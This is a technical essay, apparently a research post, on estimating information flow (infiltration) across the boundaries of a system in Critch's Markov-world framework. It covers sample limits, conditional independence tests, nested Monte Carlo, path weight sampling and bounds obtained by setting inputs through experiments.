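Suppose that the viscera of a system normally stay in one fixed state. At each step, there is a 1/N probability that they copy a message of m new fair coin flips from the environment. A copied message carries m ln 2 nats about the environment and the fixed state carries none, so the infiltration is (m ln 2)/N nats per step. If N is a million, messages of 1.44 million bits produce a flow of about 1 nat per step, and messages of 144 million bits (18 megabytes) produce about 100 nats. For any fixed N, the flow grows without limit as m increases.

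The outlier risk lemma of McAllester and Stratos implies that a recording of N independent steps from the leaking system contains no leak with probability at least a quarter. Such a recording looks exactly like one from a sealed system. Let U be any rule that computes an upper bound from N samples and is valid with probability 0.99 for every system. In the leaking system, U falls below the true flow F in at most 1% of all recordings, and so in at most 4% of those without a leak. For a sealed system, U is therefore at least F at least 96% of the time. This holds for every F, so U must be infinite at least 96% of the time. Making the leak rarer and the message longer raises that figure to 99%, and a rule that ignores the data could do equally well.

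One real number on each side is enough to carry the message, as a similar example by Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020) shows in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*. X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is usually an independent number. With a small probability q, Y is instead −X with an error of at most e^(−a), which makes the mutual information at least aq. For one leak in a million steps to give a flow of 1 nat, a must be a million, so Y has to match −X to about 434,000 decimal places. Keeping every reading within a fixed range does not rule this out, because a number between 0 and 1 can have any number of digits.

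### What a limit on the message restores

No physical quantity carries 434,000 meaningful digits, and an investigator who knows how large a message can be can put a much tighter bound on the flow. If the next viscera and active boundary (V′, A′) have M possible states, no message exceeds ln M nats. Suppose they consist of 1,000 binary cells, and a million independent samples all show the same state. With 99% confidence, the probability p of any other state is then at most about 4.6 in a million. The infiltration cannot exceed the entropy of (V′, A′), which is at most h(p) + p ln M, or 0.0033 nats. With a tolerance of 0.01 nats, this boundary therefore counts as intact, whatever the distribution.

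Without a limit on M, the same data would still bound how often an unseen leak occurs (p), but not how much information it carries, so p ln M could be arbitrarily large. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) similarly bounds the probability of the most likely unseen state, for any number of states.

This guarantee works only because the interior hardly ever changes. In a living system, the next viscera vary at every step, and most of their entropy may have nothing to do with the environment. An investigator who knows the noise in the transition rule can subtract it. Otherwise they have to estimate the joint probabilities, and the number of samples they need depends on how many states each side has. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* gives intervals that hold for every distribution on a known, finite set of states. In one of its examples, a noisy binary channel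 carries 0.105 bits. With 100,000 samples, the simplest interval has an upper end of 0.256 bits, and a refined version has an upper end of 0.157 bits.

The simplest 95% confidence interval requires about 22 million samples to stay within 0.01 nats of the observed value, even with one binary cell on each side. With ten cells on each side, it requires about 12 trillion. These figures are for mutual information without conditioning.

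For continuous variables, Pichler and colleagues obtain confidence bounds if the investigator knows both a range containing all the values and a limit on how steeply the density can change. Neither condition is enough on its own. Their method sorts the data into bins, and one term in its error bound is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of bins to samples. With 20 variables, the theorem requires more than 20 bins per variable, so with a million samples this term alone exceeds 45 nats. Pichler and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

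Limiting only the average size of the message does not help much. *Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation*, by Cohen, Kontorovich and colleagues, proves that even if an investigator knows the entropy is at most h, every estimator has a worst-case error of at least a fixed fraction of h at any sample size n. The proof uses another rare event, whose probability of 1/(2n) is spread over an enormous number of states.

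Limiting the average of (ln p)², where p is the probability of the observed state, makes estimation possible, but estimates improve slowly with more samples. If that average is at most 100, the entropy is at most 10 nats. With a million samples, the error bound that Cohen and colleagues prove is still about 14.5 nats, which is more than the largest possible entropy.

Lower bounds do not have this problem. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes a general way to compute them, which is to find the smallest value of the quantity among all distributions close enough to the observed frequencies. For ordinary mutual information, this minimum can be positive, whereas the maximum over the same distributions is infinite because some of them contain rare leaks. For infiltration between continuous variables, even the minimum is zero.

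### Dependence hidden in the digits

For continuous variables, a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate is no use even for deciding whether the flow is zero. Zero infiltration means that X = (V′, A′) and Y = E are independent given Z = (V, A, P), so this is a test of conditional independence. Shah and Peters proved that if the false-alarm rate of such a test never exceeds α, the test detects even a large flow with probability at most α, however long the recording and even if all the variables are bounded.

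Shuffling the Y-values controls false alarms in a test of ordinary independence, whatever the distribution. It doesn't give the same guarantee for conditional independence given a continuous Z, because no two samples share the same value of Z, so no shuffle exactly preserves how Y depends on Z.

The proof hides one variable in the digits of another. It starts with a leaking system that has a single continuous reading P on its boundary. In a second system, the digits of P after the fiftieth binary place encode the state of the environment, rounded to some fine scale, and independent noise replaces the environment's detail below that scale. P changes by less than 2⁻⁵⁰, but its exact value now determines the rounded environment, so V′ gives no further information about the environment and the infiltration is zero. A test that does not respond to such small changes gives the same result for both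 systems. It may report a leak in the second system, which is sealed, with probability at most α, so it detects the leak in the first no more often. A test could examine the later digits too, but there are many ways to hide the rounded environment in them. Shah and Peters show that, for any given test, at least one of these ways defeats it.

*Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* gives a simpler construction. Neykov and colleagues divide the range of each variable into m equal intervals, then divide each interval of Z into m² slots, one for each pair of X and Y intervals. They move each Z to a random point within its interval, in the slot that matches its X and Y, and redraw X and Y independently within their intervals. The new Z determines which intervals X and Y are in, so X and Y are independent given the new Z. With m = 1,000, no value moves by more than a thousandth of its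 range.

Physically, the sealed twin has a sensor that registers the environment in the far digits of its reading, and its viscera respond to those digits. The recording alone cannot rule out such a sensor, though few investigators would believe in one.

### Assumptions that make a test possible

The smoothness assumption of Neykov and colleagues rules out such sensors. It requires that

‖p(x|z) − p(x|z′)‖₁ ≤ L |z − z′|

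and similarly for Y, where the left-hand side is the total difference between the two distributions. The hidden-digit system breaks this rule unless L is enormous, because a tiny change in P can correspond to a completely different environment.

Under this assumption and a similar one for dependent distributions, Neykov and colleagues work out how far a distribution must be from conditional independence for a test to detect the dependence reliably. They measure the distance in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. If X and Y have a fixed number of values, the smallest detectable distance shrinks as n^(−2/5), so halving it takes 5.7 times as much data. If X and Y are continuous, it shrinks as n^(−2s/(5s+2)), where s measures the smoothness of their joint density. At s = 1, halving the distance takes 11 times as much data.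 No test can improve on these rates. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Wasserstein Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Wasserman and colleagues, 2023) weakens the smoothness condition to also allow distributions in which single values have positive probability.

The rates apply when Z is a single number. If V, A and P together contain 100 continuous variables, even ten bins for each would give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

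Passing even a reliable test does not show that the flow is small. The system with a rare leak is within a total variation distance of 1/N of a sealed one, however long its messages are. A test that detects every distance above 0.01 would therefore usually pass a system that leaks at one step in a million, even if the average flow were 100 nats. To infer a small flow from a small distance, the investigator again needs a limit on message size.

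*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead assumes that X tends to increase with Z. It also lists knowing the distribution of X given Z as an alternative to assuming smoothness. An experimenter who randomises the inputs knows this distribution and can run an exact test.

Shah and Peters propose a test in which the investigator predicts X from Z and Y from Z, multiplies the two prediction errors at each step, and checks whether the products average zero. Under mild conditions, the false alarm rate stays near the chosen level in large samples if the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating the conditional averages of X and Y given Z shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size.

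This test misses some leaks entirely. In the earlier encryption example, V′ records whether a fair coin V inside the system differs from a fair coin E outside. Given V, the best prediction for both V′ and E is one half. The product of the two prediction errors is +¼ when V is 0 and −¼ when V is 1, so it averages zero even though a full bit leaks. The investigator could find the leak by multiplying one error by a suitable function of V, but would have to choose that function without looking at the data used for the test.

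The theorem may not explain most of the failures that investigators encounter. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* studies a popular test based on kernels, which are functions that score how similar two values are. The paper traces false alarms largely to errors in estimating how X and Y depend on Z. The test needs a suitable kernel for Z to detect dependence, but choosing one tends to increase false alarms.

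Requiring a valid false-alarm rate only in the long run does not solve the problem either. Sutherland shows that two published claims of tests that would eventually detect every dependence rest on incorrect proofs. If such a test estimates the dependence and raises an alarm above a threshold that shrinks to zero as data accumulate, then for some conditionally independent distribution its false-alarm probability comes arbitrarily close to one at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

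### Testing with finitely many states

If every variable has finitely many states, conditions eventually recur and testing becomes possible. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, ask how many samples it takes to distinguish a flow of exactly zero from one of at least ε. For ordinary mutual information between variables with a and b values, where a is at least b, they find that the number is

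min{ a^(3/4) b^(1/4) / ε, a^(2/3) b^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) }

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. This many samples are both sufficient and necessary. With d binary cells on each side, a and b are both 2^d, and the formula gives 2^d/ε for any ε below one. Each additional cell on both sides doubles the number.

The conditional case is harder because the investigator has no direct samples of what a sealed boundary would produce. Seyfried and colleagues construct such samples from pairs of steps with the same condition. Given (x₁, z, y₁) and (x₂, z, y₂), they form the mixed triple (x₁, z, y₂), which breaks any link between X and Y but keeps the link of each with Z. They then test whether mixed and genuine triples have the same distribution. When many values of Z are rare, most of the samples are needed to find steps with matching conditions. If the condition also has 2^d values, about 2^(7d/4)/ε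 samples are enough, and Seyfried and colleagues conjecture that this is the best possible.

| Binary cells in each variable | Samples without a condition | Samples with a condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 19 million |
| 20 | 100 million | 3.4 trillion |
| 30 | 110 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4.1 × 10³³ |

The table uses ε = 0.01 nats and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

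For infiltration, the condition has more possible values than either of the other variables. With ten binary cells in each of V, A, P and E, the condition has 2³⁰ values, (V′, A′) has 2²⁰ and E has 2¹⁰. The formula for the conditional case then gives about 5 × 10¹³ samples, which matches the proven lower limit here. Collecting them at a million per second would take about a year and a half. At the same rate, the plug-in estimator would take nearly two million years to bring its bias down to 0.01 nats.

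A pass on this test shows that the flow is below ε, with a confidence that the investigator can raise by repeating the test on new data. An intact boundary requires this kind of guarantee, which is possible here because the number of states is known. But the test may give either answer when the flow is between zero and ε, so a boundary with a harmless leak of 0.001 nats might fail.

### A leak that only the whole group reveals

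The number of samples grows so quickly because a leak can depend on many variables at once without depending on any smaller group of them. Suppose the environment contains d fair bits, independent of each other and of V, A and P. Suppose also that the only leak is that V′ equals their parity (XOR), which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Someone who knows d − 1 of the bits still knows nothing about V′, because the remaining bit is a fair coin that decides whether the total is odd or even. Every group of fewer than d bits therefore shows zero flow. All d together determine V′, and the flow is ln 2, or one bit. If an investigator adds the environment's bits one at a time, the chain rule splits the total into

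I(V′; E₁, …, E_d) = 0 + 0 + … + 0 + ln 2

If the viscera store the parity of 10 cells out of 1,000, a search that keeps only variables that look informative on their own would discard all ten. Checking every group of a given size soon becomes impractical as the size grows. There are 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten cells.

A general test can treat the d bits as a single variable with 2^d states. V′ has only two states, so the formula of Seyfried and colleagues gives roughly 2^(2d/3) samples for a flow of one bit, or about a trillion when d = 60.

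An investigator who already suspects a parity needs far fewer samples. There are 2⁶⁰ possible groups among 60 bits, and each wrong group predicts V′ correctly only half the time. After 70 samples, the chance that any wrong group has predicted every value is below one in a thousand. The investigator doesn't have to try every group, since each sample gives a linear equation and Gaussian elimination can solve for the right one. If noise sometimes flips V′, however, elimination fails because it treats every equation as exact.

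This shortcut depends on the simple form of parity. Suppose instead that V′ follows a fixed table, in which a separate coin toss has set the entry for each of the 2⁶⁰ environment states to 0 or 1. The flow is again almost exactly one bit. But until an environment state recurs, the recorded values of V′ are indistinguishable from fresh coin tosses, and the first recurrence takes about a billion samples.

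## Computing the flow from a world model

If a system's viscera follow a fixed table of 2⁶⁰ coin tosses, a recording looks like noise for about a billion steps. But someone who has the table can calculate the flow from it without recording anything.

Critch's transition rule and the distribution over starting states are together like such a table for the whole world. The limits on what samples can guarantee therefore do not apply to someone who can evaluate the rule, but the calculation may still be very large.

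### The prediction that ignores the environment

Write x for the next viscera and active boundary (v′, a′), z for the present viscera and boundary (v, a, p), and e for the present environment. The infiltration at one step is the average, over histories that the rule generates, of

ln [ p(x|z,e) / p(x|z) ]

The rule gives the numerator, and averaging it over the environments compatible with z gives the denominator:

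p(x|z) = Σ p(e|z) p(x|z,e)

If the environment has 1,000 binary cells, this sum can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. The rule's structure can sometimes shorten it. In a cellular automaton, each cell's update depends only on its neighbours, so only the environment cells that touch the viscera or the active boundary affect x. If there are ten of these, the sum has 1,024 terms.

The weights p(e|z) are harder to compute. The system and its surroundings have influenced each other for as long as the world has run, so z carries information about e. Simulating until the same z comes up again takes as many steps as waiting for it in a recording. Inferring e from z can be just as hard. If the passive boundary holds a cryptographic hash of the environment, finding the compatible environments means inverting the hash. The weights are easy to compute only in special cases, such as the first step when the starting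 distribution makes E independent of everything else.

### Nested Monte Carlo

Suppose that the investigator can draw environments from p(e|z). The standard method is to simulate N steps and, for each one, draw M fresh environments e₁, …, e_M compatible with its z. The estimate is the average over the N steps of

ln p(x|z,e) − ln [ (1/M) Σ p(x|z,eₘ) ]

Statisticians call this nested Monte Carlo because each term of the outer average contains another average. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that such estimates are generally biased for any finite M, however large N is, so both M and N must grow. *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) confirms the slower convergence on an example that, like this one, takes the logarithm of the inner average.

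For infiltration, the direction of the bias is known. As with MINE, taking the logarithm of a sample average makes the subtracted term too low, so the estimate is too high on average. For large M the excess is about

( E[r] − 1 ) / 2M, where r = p(x|z,e) / p(x|z)

and the average is over simulated steps. Since the average of r is at least e^I for a flow of I nats, the work grows exponentially with the flow. Keeping the bias to 0.01 nats takes at least 1.1 million environments per step if the flow is 10 nats, and 24 billion if it is 20. At a sealed boundary every environment gives the same prediction, so the estimate is exactly zero. Counting and critics have no such protection against false leaks.

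Suppose V′ = aV + cE + noise, and nothing else leaks. E is a standard Gaussian independent of V, A and P, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and c and σ are both 0.1. The infiltration is then ½ ln(1 + c²/σ²) = ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats. Since E[r] is 2, using 100 environments per step gives a bias of about 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of ln r is 0.71, so 20,000 steps give a standard error of 0.005 nats too. The calculation evaluates the rule about two million times.

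Making the estimate ten times as accurate takes 100 times as many steps and ten times as many environments per step, or 1,000 times the work. Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto (2018), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains*, reduce this factor to 100. They do most of the calculation with a small M, then estimate the corrections from repeatedly doubling M. For each correction, they compare the logarithm of the average over all the draws with the mean of the logarithms of the averages over each half. The errors nearly cancel, so the later corrections need few steps. The improvement depends on extreme values of r being rare enough.

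Goda and colleagues also warn that the inner average can be zero when only a narrow range of causes could have produced the observed result. If the viscera copy 60 fair coins, 1,000 random environments will almost certainly include no match, and the estimate is infinite. Adding the true environment e to the inner average turns the estimate into InfoNCE, with the transition rule as its critic. Its expected value never exceeds the infiltration, so the two versions bracket the answer on average. With the 60 coins, they give 6.9 nats and infinity, a range too wide to be useful. An investigator can do better by oversampling environments that would explain x and weighting the samples to correct for this.

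### Every decision rule gives an upper bound

There is a way to avoid the inner average altogether, and it comes from Critch's own definitions. Let r(x|z) now be any decision rule, which predicts x from z alone. For every x, z and e,

ln [ p(x|z,e) / r(x|z) ] = ln [ p(x|z,e) / p(x|z) ] + ln [ p(x|z) / r(x|z) ]

Averaging over histories turns the left-hand side into the rule's average divergence from the true transition rule. The first term on the right becomes the infiltration. The second doesn't involve e, and its average is the divergence of p(x|z) from r(x|z), which measures how badly the rule does even for a prediction that ignores the environment. Therefore

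average divergence of the decision rule = infiltration + the rule's own misfit

Since the misfit is never negative, every decision rule gives an upper bound on the infiltration. The bound is exact for the best rule, p(x|z).

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives this average divergence as one example of a description error, and says that if a decision rule fits well, infiltration "can't be too large". The identity makes this precise, because it shows that infiltration is at most the description error at every step, so the same bound holds for an average or a maximum over time. The bound fails for the post's other example, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one prediction into another. If c and σ in the linear system are both one millionth, the infiltration is still 0.35 nats, but the best decision rule is only about a millionth away from the truth in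 Wasserstein distance.

In the original linear system, the true rule predicts a Gaussian with mean aV + cE and variance 0.01. Without E, the best prediction has mean aV and variance 0.02, because the environment's influence now counts as noise. The table shows the description error, in nats, for decision rules with other variances.

| Predicted variance | Infiltration | Misfit | Description error |
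|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The first row is for the rule that ignores E's contribution to the variance. An error in the mean can produce a larger description error. If V has variance one and the decision rule has the right variance but its value of a is off by 0.1, the description error rises to 0.60 nats.

An investigator can't tell from the description error alone how much of it is misfit. A sealed system that runs a complicated program will look leaky if the investigator's decision rule doesn't follow the program. An investigator who has the transition rule can build a decision rule from it by fixing the environment at some default value e₀, so that r(x|z) = p(x|z,e₀). This rule follows whatever the viscera do, and its description error is zero if e has no influence on x. In the linear system, setting e₀ to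 zero gives the first row of the table.

Averaging the predictions for M default environments usually gives a tighter bound. This average is the inner average of nested Monte Carlo, so nested Monte Carlo also uses a decision rule, and its upward bias is that rule's misfit. The estimate therefore remains an upper bound, on average, even if the investigator draws the environments from the wrong distribution, as long as the draws do not depend on the true e or x. With the wrong distribution, however, the bound may be loose. For example, suppose P holds a copy of a fair coin in the environment and the viscera read the same coin directly. The infiltration is zero because P already reveals the coin, but environments drawn without regard to P give a bound of ln 2.

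A similar identity holds for exfiltration. Critch calls a rule that predicts (P′, E′) from A, P and E a situation rule, and its average divergence from the true rule is at least the exfiltration. E′ may be enormous, but the parts of it that never depend on the viscera V have the same probability whether or not V is given, so they cancel from the ratio.

These bounds resemble the difference of entropies, but they use the rule's exact noise instead of the second fitted model. This leaves only one error, and its sign is known.

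### Path weight sampling

Biophysicists have developed similar calculations for whole trajectories. *Path Weight Sampling* (Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde, 2022) computes the mutual information between the full history of an input, such as a nutrient's concentration, and the full history of a cell's response. It assumes a master equation, which gives the rate of every possible jump in the system's state. The probability of an output trajectory, given the input, is the probability of its starting state, times the rate of each jump that occurred, times the probability of no jump during each interval between jumps. A program can add up the logarithms of these factors as the simulation runs.

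*Mutual Information Rate* (2025) lists three general requirements for the method: an easy way to sample inputs, an easy way to sample outputs for a given input, and an efficient way to evaluate the probability of an output given its input.

The remaining computation is nested Monte Carlo. For each simulated output, the simplest version draws fresh inputs and averages the output's probability given each one. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so almost none of the fresh inputs could plausibly have produced a long output. The few plausible inputs contribute most of the average, and if the sample misses them, the estimated probability of the output is too low and the estimated information too high. This is why, as Reinhardt and colleagues note, the simplest version works best when there is not too much information to measure.

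The most successful version grows the inputs in short segments. After each segment, it weights every input by how well it explains the latest part of the output, then resamples, so inputs with high weights tend to be duplicated and those with low weights tend to be dropped. In a test with one molecule controlling the production of another, 128 inputs per output were enough for the result to settle. The simplest version still gave results that were too high for long trajectories.

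Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde's method, which they describe as exact, is exact only in the limit of infinitely many inputs. With a finite number, the logarithm makes the result too high on average.

The basic method also assumes that the output doesn't influence the input, but organisms act on their surroundings. Das and ten Wolde (2024) handle this feedback in *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling* by computing transfer entropy, the information that one variable's past adds about another's next step, given the other's own past. They hold the observed trajectories fixed, simulate many versions of the hidden variables around them, and resample these versions as before. The calculation needs separate sets of simulations for predicting the next step with and without the first variable's past.

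The results were compared with those from two common approximations on a linear and a nonlinear model. The table gives the flow in hundredths of a nat per unit of model time.

| Method | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Path weight sampling | 3.98 ± 0.06 | 4.23 ± 0.10 |
| Gaussian formula | 3.90 ± 0.33 | 5.33 ± 0.46 |
| KSG | 5.82 ± 0.07 | 2.25 ± 0.04 |

KSG's estimate was about 50% too high on one model and about 50% too low on the other, with small error bars both times. An exact formula for the linear model gives 3.90, so path weight sampling was about 2% too high there. The inner bias or the finite time step could explain the difference. Path weight sampling took 1.9 hours of computing time on this model, compared with 76 hours for KSG.

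Ordinary transfer entropy is not infiltration, because it includes information that reaches the viscera through the passive boundary. Das and ten Wolde show that their method also works for a conditional version, which takes the past of a third variable as known. With E as the source, (V, A) as the target and P as the third variable, this comes close to Critch's measure. The difference is that it conditions on the whole past of V, A and P, and infiltration only on their present. In a Markov world, the past adds nothing about the next step once the entire present state is known, so

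infiltration = conditional transfer entropy + I( X ; past of V, A, P | present V, A, P )

where X is (V′, A′) and each quantity refers to a single step. Conditional transfer entropy is therefore a lower bound on infiltration. The two can differ by the whole flow. Suppose a coin in the environment keeps its value, the passive boundary displays it once and then goes blank, and the viscera later copy the coin directly. The infiltration at that later step is one bit, but the conditional transfer entropy is zero, because the past of P had already revealed the coin.

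Together with a good decision rule, conditional transfer entropy gives upper and lower bounds on the infiltration. Computing the upper bound does not require knowing which environments are compatible with z. The estimate of the lower bound is biased upward, so it requires enough simulated environments to make that bias small.

### When the model is wrong

All these methods calculate the flow in the model, which may differ from the flow in the world. In 2022, Reinhardt and colleagues modelled the network that *Escherichia coli* uses to sense nutrients, taking its parameters from the literature. The information rate they computed was about four times the rate found in an earlier experiment.

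The main cause was that the model had too little noise. Published estimates suggested about 400 independent clusters of six receptors each. A cell's output is steadier when it averages over more clusters, and the real output fluctuated far too much for 400. A model with nine clusters of 15 receptors reproduced the measured noise and response, and the computed rate then agreed with the experiment. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the experimenters had calculated their rate from the same measurements, using a Gaussian formula. The exact calculation did show that this formula was accurate for the fitted model.

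In the linear system, the computed flow is sensitive to the predicted noise. If a model has the right c but puts σ at 0.09 instead of 0.1, the computed infiltration rises from 0.35 to 0.40 nats. At 0.05 it is 0.80. When the noise is small compared with the leak, each halving of σ adds about 0.69 nats. A model that predicts only the average next state, as many simulators do, has no noise, so the flow it implies is infinite for any smooth leak from a continuous environment.

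A learned model can also contain leaks that the world does not. Suppose the boundary is sealed, the environment consists of d independent standard Gaussian variables, and an investigator fits V′ by linear regression to N recorded steps. Every true weight on the environment is zero, but each fitted weight is off by about σ/√N. The squares of d such weights add up to about dσ²/N, so when N is much larger than d, the infiltration in the fitted model is roughly

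½ ln( 1 + d/N )

whatever the noise level. With 1,000 environment variables and 10,000 steps, this is about 0.05 nats, five times a tolerance of 0.01. It takes about 50,000 steps to bring the false leak down to the tolerance. Computing the model's flow more precisely would not help.

It is safer to use the model only to score real data. Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2025), in *ML-PWS*, train a neural network to predict the response x of a system to an input s, in a setting where the distribution of inputs p(s) is known. If q(x|s) is the learned prediction, they calculate q(x) by averaging q(x|s) over that distribution, then average ln[ q(x|s)/q(x) ] over the measured responses. The expected result is

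I − D( p(x|s) ‖ q(x|s) ) + D( p(x) ‖ q(x) )

where the first divergence is an average over inputs. Discarding s cannot make the true and the learned distributions easier to tell apart, so the second divergence never exceeds the first, and the result is a lower bound on the mutual information, however poor the network. This argument fails if q(x) comes from a separately trained model, as in the difference of entropies, or if the network generates the responses itself.

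In one test, the input affected only the variances and correlation of two outputs. The bound was far too low with little data but reached the true value with about 1,000 training trajectories, while MINE, SMILE and InfoNCE gave estimates near zero. A network built to ignore the correlation still gave a valid bound. Reinhardt and colleagues also applied the method to 50 nerve cells from a salamander's retina. The model predicted the cells' responses nearly as well as repeated recordings predicted each other.

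This guarantee holds only if the scored responses are separate from the training data, because overfitting can otherwise raise the result. The average that gives q(x) must also include enough inputs, because too few make the result too high. For infiltration, the investigator would also need the distribution of environments given V, A and P, which a recording of a large system doesn't supply.

If a channel never operates in the training data, as with a leak that opens only when a cell divides, the data provide no evidence for including it in the model. Simulating the model for a trillion steps would add no information beyond what was in the recording. More generally, the flow in a model fitted to N samples is a function of those samples, so the limits on distribution-free bounds still apply. Overcoming them requires knowledge from another source, such as chemistry or a program's source code.

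### Rare events in the simulation

Even with the true rule, a simulation can miss a rare leak, just as a recording can. Suppose a valve opens only when 20 particular environment cells, all fair coins, equal 1, and that the viscera then copy 100,000 other fair coins. The valve opens about once in a million steps, and the infiltration is about 0.066 nats. The valve has about a 90% chance of staying closed throughout a simulation of 100,000 steps. If it does, the estimated infiltration is zero, and so is the measured description error of a decision rule that assumes a closed valve. The identity guarantees an upper bound only for the true average, which can differ from the average over a single run.

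Someone who has the rule and notices the valve can simulate only the states in which it is open, then multiply the resulting flow by the probability of those states, 2⁻²⁰. But in a rule with millions of parts, everyone may overlook the valve.

The description error can also be bounded in every state, instead of averaged over a simulation. Suppose that only two cells of the viscera read the environment, and that noise flips each of them independently with probability 0.45. A decision rule that treats both cells as fair coins and otherwise follows the true rule has a divergence of 0.005 nats per cell in every state of the world. The infiltration therefore cannot exceed 0.01 nats however the environment behaves, which shows without any simulation that the boundary is intact.

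Such bounds are easiest to find when the rule is simple and few of its parts cross the boundary, but they can be far too high. For the valve, the worst state has a divergence of at least 69,000 nats, about a million times the average flow, under any decision rule in which the valve is closed most of the time and the copied coins are fair.

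## Setting the inputs instead of observing them

The valve in the last example opens about once in a million steps when the system runs by itself. An experimenter who can set the 20 environment cells can open it at every step, even without knowing the transition rule.

### A channel that nobody uses

Infiltration depends on the distribution of histories as well as on the transition rule. Suppose the viscera copy a coin in the environment at every step. The flow is 0.693 nats per step if the coin is fair, 0.056 nats if it lands heads 1% of the time, and zero if it always lands tails, even though the transition rule is the same in all three cases. Mutual information here measures what Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, call the factual influence of one variable on another. They contrast it with the potential influence, which also takes account of inputs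 that rarely or never occur.

The choice of histories can create boundaries by accident. Lenia is a cellular automaton whose cells take continuous values, and some of its patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid while keeping their shape. A glider seems to have a boundary because it survives many kinds of disturbance. But if the distribution contains only histories in which one glider crosses an empty grid, the environment is always the same, so the infiltration is zero. A split straight through the glider would also have zero infiltration, because each half determines the other.

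Histories in which projectiles hit the glider test such splits, but someone has to decide which collisions to include and how often. One answer is to include whatever is produced by stable mechanisms in that world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce supply of food. This rules out starting states so precisely arranged that no mechanism would produce them, but it doesn't determine how many guns there should be.

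In Critch's Markov world, the present state contains every cause of the next one, so the probabilities of the next state are the same whether the system reached the present state by itself or an experimenter put it there. Observed and interventional transition probabilities therefore agree for every state that occurs in a complete recording, and interventions add coverage of the states that don't. Janzing and colleagues point out that observation can't reveal how a mechanism responds to combinations of causes that never occur, even if one knows which variables affect which. In a world with 1,000 binary cells, almost no combination ever occurs.

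### Causes outside the recording

Few recordings are complete, and an unrecorded common cause can make a sealed boundary appear to leak. Suppose a cell has a sealed boundary and responds to daylight through a sensor in P. The investigator records the water temperature but not the sensor. Daylight also warms the water, so the temperature helps predict the viscera's next state, and the investigator reports infiltration that doesn't exist. If the investigator instead sets the temperature by tossing a coin, it no longer depends on daylight and the false leak disappears.

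A common cause can also mask an influence. Suppose salt leaks into the cell, and a pump inside tracks the salt level outside and removes exactly as much as enters. Let V′ = E − H + noise, where E is the outside level, H is the pump's setting, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Normally H equals E, so V′ is pure noise and appears unrelated to the salt outside. If the experimenter draws a new E before the pump can adjust, and E and H each have variance one, then V′ has ½ ln(2.01/1.01), or 0.34 nats, of mutual information with E. Recording the pump would not have revealed the leak in the undisturbed cell, because H already determines E there and the infiltration under the natural distribution is therefore zero.

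Random inputs also remove most of the difficulty of conditioning on the boundary. Let S be an input that the experimenter draws at random and places in the environment, independently of the present V, A and P. Let R be any reading of the next viscera and active boundary. Then

I(R;S) ≤ I( (V′,A′,V,A,P) ; S ) = I( (V′,A′) ; S | V,A,P ) ≤ I( (V′,A′) ; E | V,A,P )

The first step holds because a reading can't contain more information than the variables it comes from. The equality follows from the difference formula, where the subtracted term is zero because V, A and P carry no information about S. The last step holds because S is part of E. A lower bound on the ordinary mutual information between R and S is therefore a lower bound on infiltration under the experimental distribution, even if nobody recorded V, A or P. With observed inputs, conditioning on 60 noisy cells was enough to reduce the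 best guarantee to zero.

Recording the present state can still raise the bound, for instance if the viscera encrypt the input with their own random bit. The first inequality still holds if R includes V, A and P.

The reading has to come one time step after the input, because a later reading may contain information that arrived through the passive boundary, which is ordinary perception. But if the experimenter holds P fixed during the wait, the information recovered after several steps is at most the sum of the infiltration at those steps, so a delayed reading can still reveal a leak.

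### Inputs of known entropy

The information that R carries about the input S is H(S) − H(S|R). The experimenter chose the distribution of S and so knows the first term exactly. The average log loss of any decoder that predicts S from R is an upper bound on the second term, so subtracting it from H(S) gives a lower bound on the flow. The difference-of-entropies estimator gives no such bound, because it has to estimate both terms.

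Suppose that an experimenter injects a fresh random string of 100 bits in each of 1,000 trials, and that a decoder recovers the whole string exactly in 95% of them. Fano's inequality turns the error rate into a bound. Someone who has the decoder's guess needs at most h₂(p) bits to learn whether it is wrong, where p is the probability of an error and h₂ is the entropy, in bits, of an event with that probability. If the guess is wrong, 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 strings remain, so learning the right one takes at most another 100 bits. The flow is therefore at least

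100 − h₂(0.05) − 0.05 × 100 = 94.7 bits

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the same inequality to bound how much a person's behaviour reveals about which of several equally likely goals they have.

The true error rate may be higher than 5%. If the trials are independent and the experimenter fixed the decoder beforehand, then after 950 successes in 1,000 trials they can be 99% confident that the success rate is at least 93.2%. A rate that high guarantees nearly 93 bits (64 nats) of mutual information. Under McAllester and Stratos's limit, a distribution-free method could certify at most 27 bits from 1,000 samples. Their limit doesn't apply here because it relies on the possibility that the samples came from a distribution with only about 17 million different input–output pairs.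 The experimenter can rule that out, knowing that the generator chooses among 2¹⁰⁰ strings.

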